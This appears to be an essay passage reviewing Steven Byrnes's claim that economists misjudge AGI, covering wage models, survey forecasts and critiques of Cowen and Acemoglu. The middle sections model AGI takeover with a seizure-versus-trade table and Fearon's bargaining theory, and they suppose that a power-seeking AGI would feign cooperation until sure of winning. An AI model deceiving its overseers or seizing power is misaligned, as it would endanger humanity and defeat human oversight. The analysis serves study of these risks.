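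The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If land is also scarce, people in the zone have to outbid the AGI economy for it. Similar competition between humans and AGIs for equipment lowers pay in the earlier growth model. Restrepo responds that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and income from land together would still rise. That increase would benefit landowners but not their tenants.

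The guarantee also applies to total wages, not to each worker's wages. If compute is already plentiful when AI becomes able to do the last of the tasks that a group of workers can do, their pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

### Jobs for people who want people

Some customers will want a human however good the machines are. One reader of Byrnes's January post pointed out that people still dominate chess tournaments, although no human can beat a computer. Restrepo is skeptical that this extends to everything we now regard as personal. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better artificial doctor because it lacked the human touch. He models such preferences as a high α, assuming that enough compute could make up for what the machine lacks.

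Byrnes thinks the only remotely plausible jobs for people are those that appeal to human customers, but *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* argues that people couldn't live on these jobs alone. Suppose the hairdressers and musicians in a town spend 30 cents of every dollar on goods made by AI, and nobody outside the town hires them. If they start with a million dollars of savings, the total shrinks by 30% each time they spend it, leaving less than $30,000 after ten rounds. They need another source of income, such as capital or welfare, and Byrnes sees little reason to care whether they are employable once they have it.

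People without capital would care, because if a few families owned nearly everything, the rest might depend on those families to hire them as waiters and musicians. Elsewhere in the discussion, Byrnes says that people without capital would have a great chance of doing OK through charity, a universal basic income or such jobs. But this again depends on humans still owning capital and on the law still protecting them, including from expropriation and violence. Smith and Tabarrok also assume that humans own the AIs.

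### When taking beats trading

Byrnes's fourth argument, which he considers the most important, is about what happens if those conditions fail. Introductory economics proves that even selfish parties do better by trading than by staying isolated. Sometimes, though, a selfish party does best by killing people and taking their property. He thinks of AGI as a new intelligent species that will eventually be faster, smarter, better coordinated and more numerous than humans.

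Anyone who has seen films about robots or learned about colonialism will ask what such a species would want, who would have the power to use force, and whether AGIs that were friendly at first might turn on people later. Byrnes says economics students stop asking these questions because they learn that AGI is capital, like an injection-molding machine, which would never wipe out humanity.

The textbook result assumes that somebody enforces property rights, so anyone who turns down a trade keeps what they already own. The table below gives the yearly incomes of a strong and a weak party and adds the option of seizure. It assumes that the strong party can take everything the weak one has, with certainty, at a cost of 5.

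| Choice | Strong party | Weak party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Trade | 105 | 25 | 130 |
| Seizure | 115 | 0 | 115 |

Both parties do better by trading than by staying isolated, as the textbooks prove, but the strong party does best by seizing what the other has. If seizure cost more than 15, it would do best by trading. In ordinary life, the police and the courts keep that cost high.

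Economists do have a theory of such choices. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer distinguishes making a living by production and exchange from making one by predation and conflict. He analyzes both with the usual economic tools, since a robber also weighs costs against benefits. But he largely agrees with Byrnes about how seldom economists study force. In a 1993 address he told fellow economists that the mainstream tradition had "almost entirely overlooked" crime, war and politics. He noted that none of the three words appears in the index of Alfred Marshall's classic *Principles of Economics*. He later described a modest boom in research on conflict, but said that economists had not integrated the subject into their core theory.

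### Why fight if both sides could bargain?

An argument from the political scientist James Fearon provides a more direct reply to Byrnes. Fighting causes losses, so a peaceful deal that both sides prefer almost always exists. In the table, trade produces 130 in total and seizure only 115. If the weak party pays a tribute of 12, the strong one gets 117 and the weak one keeps 13, both more than they would get under seizure. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives an example in which two parties have $100 to divide, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

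The deal may still be terrible for humans. Suppose that $100 is at stake, that AGIs have a 99% chance of winning it all in a fight, and that fighting costs them $1. Fighting is then worth $98 to them, so humans can keep at most $2. But if the economy had grown a thousandfold, 2% of it would be 20 times what humanity has now, and many people might settle for that if they could trust the AGIs to honor the deal.

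Fearon argues that rational parties fail to reach a deal for two main reasons. First, each side may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and may gain by misrepresenting them. An AGI that meant to seize power, for example, would have good reason to seem cooperative until it was sure of winning. Second, one side may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that can't be divided are also commitment problems, not a separate cause of war.

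A rapid shift of power makes commitment especially difficult. Suppose humans and AGIs have $100 to divide every year for ten years. This year each side has an even chance of winning a fight, and the winner would get all ten payments. From next year the AGIs would almost certainly win. If fighting costs each side $20, fighting now is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $20 = $480 to each, so both would prefer a binding agreement that gives each $50 a year, or $500 in all. But next year the AGIs could break the agreement at little risk. If humans expect this, peace is worth not much more than $100 to them, even if they receive all of this year's payment, so they do better to fight now. Fearon stresses that the shift in power is not enough to cause the war, since both sides would choose the agreement if the AGIs could bind themselves to it.

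A LessWrong commenter thought Byrnes was wrong to emphasize takeover. The commenter expected that AGIs would soon account for most of what goes on in the world, and that almost nobody would object because the change would look like prosperity. Eventually humanity would be such a small part of the world that the AGIs could ignore it and would have no reason to take over. The commenter added that this didn't mean anyone would survive.

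This could happen without anyone breaking the law, for example if richer buyers outbid people for energy, as Smith warns. The dangers that Byrnes says laws would have to prevent include new kinds of lethal pollution and a swarm of solar collectors that blocks out the sun. Less than a billionth of the sun's light reaches the Earth, so the swarm's owners would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for it. But people who could neither pay for the gap nor enforce a law requiring it would depend on the owners' goodwill.

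## Does studying economics cause the blind spot?

Byrnes's title combines three claims: some economists reason badly about AGI, they do so more often than other people, and their training is the reason. The first could be true without the second, since economists might make these mistakes no more often than chemists do. Even if economists do make them more often, the reason may be that economics attracts people who distrust dramatic predictions.

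### How training could hide AGI from view

A reader of the August post doubted that economics had much to do with the blind spot, since plenty of people dismiss AGI. Byrnes replied that economists spend years learning that certain things don't happen in real economies. He thinks the possibility of AGI refutes that generalization, as in his trilemma, but that economists are so steeped in it that they take it as proof against AGI. He says AGI then strikes them as incoherent, like a square circle, so they charitably assume that anyone who talks about it must mean something more sensible, and they use the term themselves for something much weaker.

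Both inferences are logically valid, so choosing between them depends on which belief has better support. Past growth is weak evidence about an economy in which machines do the thinking.

Byrnes doesn't object to economists who say that AGI would have wild consequences but don't expect it soon, or ever. He objects only if they present that forecast as obvious, because AI researchers disagree on this technical question and economists have no special expertise in it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

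Byrnes's evidence that economists do think this way comes from his reading and his conversations, including some with tenured professors and specialists in automation. He told one critic that people who took only an introductory course are irrelevant, because they have probably forgotten it. This is hard to reconcile with his post, which describes normal people asking sensible questions about robots until they take economics classes. He also doesn't say how many of the economists he talked to did understand AGI, which matters because exasperating conversations are easier to remember than good ones.

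Byrnes conceded much of this. He called the mechanism a contributing factor for at least some economists and said he might be wrong about their reasoning. He didn't think it was worth arguing much about "Bulverism", which means explaining why your opponents are wrong before showing that they are.

### Three examples from the post

Byrnes also links to examples, and he says the first shows that Tyler Cowen completely fails to understand what people worried about powerful AI are talking about. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. If growth rose from 2% to 2.5%, the economy would be about 16% larger after thirty years than if growth had stayed at 2%.

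Cowen gives several reasons to doubt that AI will greatly speed up growth. Sluggish sectors such as government take up a growing share of the economy as the others become more efficient. Even if AI produces ten times as many good drug ideas, the regulator still has to approve them. In an O-ring model, the weakest member of a team limits what the whole team achieves, and soon the weakest member will be the human. Electricity arguably took forty years to spread. Growth has also stayed close to 2% for reasons he admits he can't model, so he distrusts any prediction far from that figure.

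He adds that none of this depends on pessimism about what AI will be able to do. But the O-ring argument works only if humans stay on the team. Cowen compares AI to Star Trek technology that has landed in our backyard, and asks how long it will take us to integrate it with what humans do. An AGI in Byrnes's sense could found a firm with no humans in it, and therefore no human weak link. Here Cowen does seem to replace AGI with something weaker. His point about drug approval is different, because a company run by AGIs would still need permission to sell its medicines. An economist could understand AGI and still expect the law to slow it down.

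It is harder to blame the textbooks for Cowen's conclusion. He warns that the Solow and Romer models, the standard accounts of growth through investment and through new ideas, won't give reliable answers about AI. Yet models in this tradition produce explosive growth once workers can multiply as fast as factories can build them. Cowen concludes that growth will be slow by setting these models aside and trusting history. A LessWrong reader complained about this and suspected motivated reasoning, because when an interviewer asked whether a large rise in population would drive growth, Cowen answered that this was too much of a one-factor model.

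Cowen has since kept to a moderate position. He told a conference in New York that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs (Fortune, 2026).

The second example is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate. Acemoglu estimates the share of the economy's work that AI will affect and the savings on that work, then multiplies the two. Suppose AI can profitably take on 5% of all work and cuts the cost of that work by 14%. Productivity then rises by 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which is about the figure Karger and colleagues report from his paper. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) cites a lower figure from the same paper, under 0.53% for the decade.

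Acemoglu's result is small because his inputs are small. He concludes that most of the tasks now exposed to AI are worth little, or that AI can't yet do them reliably, or both. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel started from estimates of what the language model GPT-4 could do with supporting software and got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure. AGI would make the inputs much larger. If it could do all work at half the cost, the same multiplication would give 50%, and the true figure would be higher, since the method is accurate only for small changes.

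Byrnes complains that Acemoglu assumes, without discussing it, that nobody will develop techniques far beyond today's language models within ten years, even though those models didn't exist ten years earlier. He thinks the assumption is legitimate but belongs in the paper's first sentence, if not its title. This is a fair complaint about presentation, but it doesn't show that Acemoglu is unable to conceive of AGI. A ten-year forecast based on existing AI is reasonable to publish, and readers who disagree with its inputs can reject it.

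In his last example, Byrnes describes economists "arguing" against AGI scenarios by refusing to consider any in which AGI exists. One commenter thought this was perhaps the only example that wasn't simply about narrow AI. The commenter would accept a more modest claim, that economics teaching makes it hard to see AGI as something that could be intelligent the way a person is. Byrnes said this was what he meant.

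### What economists forecast when they have to assume advanced AI

Karger and colleagues provide better evidence, because they asked economists and other people the same questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average and described three possible levels of AI progress by 2030: slow, moderate and rapid.

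In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than humans, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, adds that this AI could run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive. That is close to Byrnes's test for AGI. The first column of the table shows average probabilities, and the others show median forecasts. Growth is the yearly average for 2045–2049.

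| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth, all things considered | Growth if progress is rapid | Adults working or seeking work in 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Economists expect the least growth from rapid AI progress, which fits the claim that they underrate AGI more than other people do. But the gap is small compared with the disagreement within each group, and economists forecast lower labor force participation than the public does. The AI experts' growth forecast of 5.3% is also far below the 30% that some of the literature discusses, so if low growth forecasts reflect a blind spot, nearly everyone has it.

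Labor market forecasts are better evidence of whether economists have pictured AGI than growth forecasts are, because measured GDP growth can stay low while the world changes a great deal. The median economist expects a richer version of the present twenty years after AI learns to run companies, with most adults still in the labor force, unemployment at 6%, and the typical household earning $100,000, up from about $81,000 in 2023.

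These answers also bear on a popular reply to Byrnes, that economists differ from him only about what AI will be able to do. The LessWrong reader who defended moving equilibria made this argument, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes the wide range of growth estimates largely to AI researchers anticipating AGI when most economists don't. In the survey, however, economists and AI experts gave almost the same odds of moderate or rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about how far AI would progress accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

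The 0.3% is low partly because these economists think AI's abilities matter little for growth, so disagreement about those abilities has little effect on their forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that gap of 13.3 points changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If it added 27 points, the same gap would change the forecast by 3.6 points. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people who chose the same scenario may have imagined different AIs. A related panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than the survey's respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts.

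The economists' written reasons resemble the mechanism that Byrnes describes. Many expected long delays, as with electricity, cars and personal computers, which are all tools that people had to learn to use. Some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. Others gave reasons that also apply to AGI, such as shortages of chips and energy, the years it takes to build power plants, and war.

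Cunningham, who is puzzled by how modest the forecasts are, answers the point about delays with a numerical example. Suppose the amount the economy could produce (its potential output) doubles every year, but adoption is so slow that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year, a rate that would take about twenty years to halve a fixed gap. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and 3.5% of the gap is more than the economy's entire initial output. Adoption this slow postpones explosive growth by a few years but can't prevent it as long as potential output keeps doubling, which depends on chips and energy.

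The survey has weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The interface prominently displayed historical data, which may have pulled forecasts toward the past. It also included a prompt to consider that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI.

### Economists on both sides

Cunningham describes having had something like the blind spot himself. He had worked on the economics of AI for two years before he, as he puts it, really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. He expects his economist friends to ask why he is wasting time on ideas that are obviously wrong, and his AI friends to ask why he bothers with ideas that are obviously right.

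Growiec, the professor who proposed the split between hardware and software, says his colleagues typically assume that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. He adds that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors play it safe, which makes publishing on transformative AI a "nightmare". If he is right, some economists who appear to have a blind spot may see the possibility of AGI clearly but write about something else because they need publications.

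*How Econ 101 makes us blinder on trade, morals, jobs with AI* is the most detailed case for blaming the teaching. It is a follow-up post by the economist who called the profession "brainwashed", who has studied and used economics for two decades and taught it for five years, and who presents the post as subjective impressions. The author argues that because economists were right that earlier machines would create more and better-paid jobs, they dismiss the warning about AI as an old fallacy. But AGI replaces the brain, in the author's view, while a tractor or a spreadsheet extends what a brain can do.

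The author goes further and suggests that the old lesson didn't have to hold even in the past. If people who got richer had wanted only more wheat, more steak and bigger cars, a few workers with machines could have satisfied them, and most others might have ended up poor without any AI. In this view, workers did well because people's wants kept becoming more varied.

Byrnes sees a similar habit in how trade is taught. Students solve problem after problem in which both countries gain. Textbooks may mention that a country could use trade to build up dangerous power, but this is hard to model simply, and students know it will barely come up in the exam. On morals, Byrnes agrees that buying a T-shirt from a sweatshop leaves the worker better off than not buying it, but he objects that textbooks treat this as settling whether the buyer is taking advantage of the worker. A reader defended the textbooks,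 saying that whether to give money to the world's poorest is a separate question.

Finally, the post criticizes introductory courses for teaching that each additional unit costs a firm more to make than the one before, which guarantees that the supply and demand curves cross. In many industries the cost falls instead. If the first unit costs $10 and the tenth costs $5, a firm that sells all ten at $5 makes a loss, so the simple competitive equilibrium breaks down. The author doesn't connect this to AI, but it bears on Byrnes's argument about experience curves, because students who have seen only rising costs will expect those costs to limit a firm's expansion.

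According to the author, the simplest models survive because they are the easiest to turn into mathematics, teach and grade, not because of free-market ideology. This explanation is more specific than Byrnes's and easier to check, since anyone can look at the exams.

*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* attributes the problem to how economists build models. They compress reality into a few variables, and their conclusions depend on what they leave out, such as whether AIs own property or reshape what people want. The essay calculates that if an analysis assumes the likelier answer to each of ten such questions, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and the result makes the analysis useless only if each mistake would overturn its conclusion. A sympathetic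 reader was disappointed not to find clear examples of models whose conclusions fail in this way, and pointed out that the predictions of explosive growth and a shrinking labor share seem to survive.

Replying to this reader, Byrnes named Anton Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids such mistakes. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Korinek in which, after AGI, productivity growth could exceed 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. The podcast Clearer Thinking notes that Korinek serves on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. Other economists also take AGI seriously, as Restrepo's model shows.

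Others who take AI seriously still expect slow change. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an article in which Charles Jones says AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, but predicts that it will add only modestly to growth in the medium term. His forecast doesn't come from ignoring AI's progress, and Byrnes's explanation doesn't obviously apply to it.

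A critic who called the post uncharitable pointed to the growing body of research on transformative AI and a Stanford class on it, mostly for graduate students. The critic also argued that strong skepticism toward grandiose claims makes economists right more often on average. Byrnes agreed that many computer scientists, neuroscientists and even AI developers are just as mistaken, and said that economists are no more to blame. He thinks economists treat AGI as another case of labor automation, computer scientists treat it as a language model from 2025, and soldiers treat it as a weapon. Training could therefore affect which mistake people make without making them more likely to be wrong.

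The same kind of explanation can also count against Byrnes's side. In a discussion on another forum, *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere not even just as a remark*, a computer science student replied to similar charges against economics by suggesting that people in technology overrate the importance of their field.

### How to isolate the effect of training

Comparing economists with everyone else can't isolate the effect of economics courses, because economists chose to take them. Suppose 50% of new economics students and 40% of new physics students dismiss AGI, and by graduation the figures are 60% and 45%. The gap at graduation is 15 points, but 10 of those already existed when the students started, so at most 5 are due to studying economics instead of physics.

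A university that uses a lottery to fill an oversubscribed economics course could run a cleaner test by following both winners and losers. It would need about 400 students in each group to detect a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. If winning raised a student's chance of taking the course by only 50 percentage points, the measured effect would halve and each group would need about 1,600 students.

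This would test the post as Byrnes wrote it. In the comments, he defended a version about reflexes that professionals develop over many years. To test that version, researchers would have to follow doctoral students in economics and other fields from before they enroll until well into their careers. Before asking for growth forecasts, they should have the students describe the AGI scenario in their own words and count how many recast AGI as a tool. Forecasts alone wouldn't be enough, since an economist may have good reasons for a low number.

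A cheaper experiment could use economists who are already trained, along with a comparison group. Researchers would randomly assign each participant one of two descriptions of the same technology, either as a new form of capital or as a hundred million workers who can copy themselves. If the word "capital" prompts the expectations that Byrnes describes, the wording should change the economists' forecasts more than the other group's.
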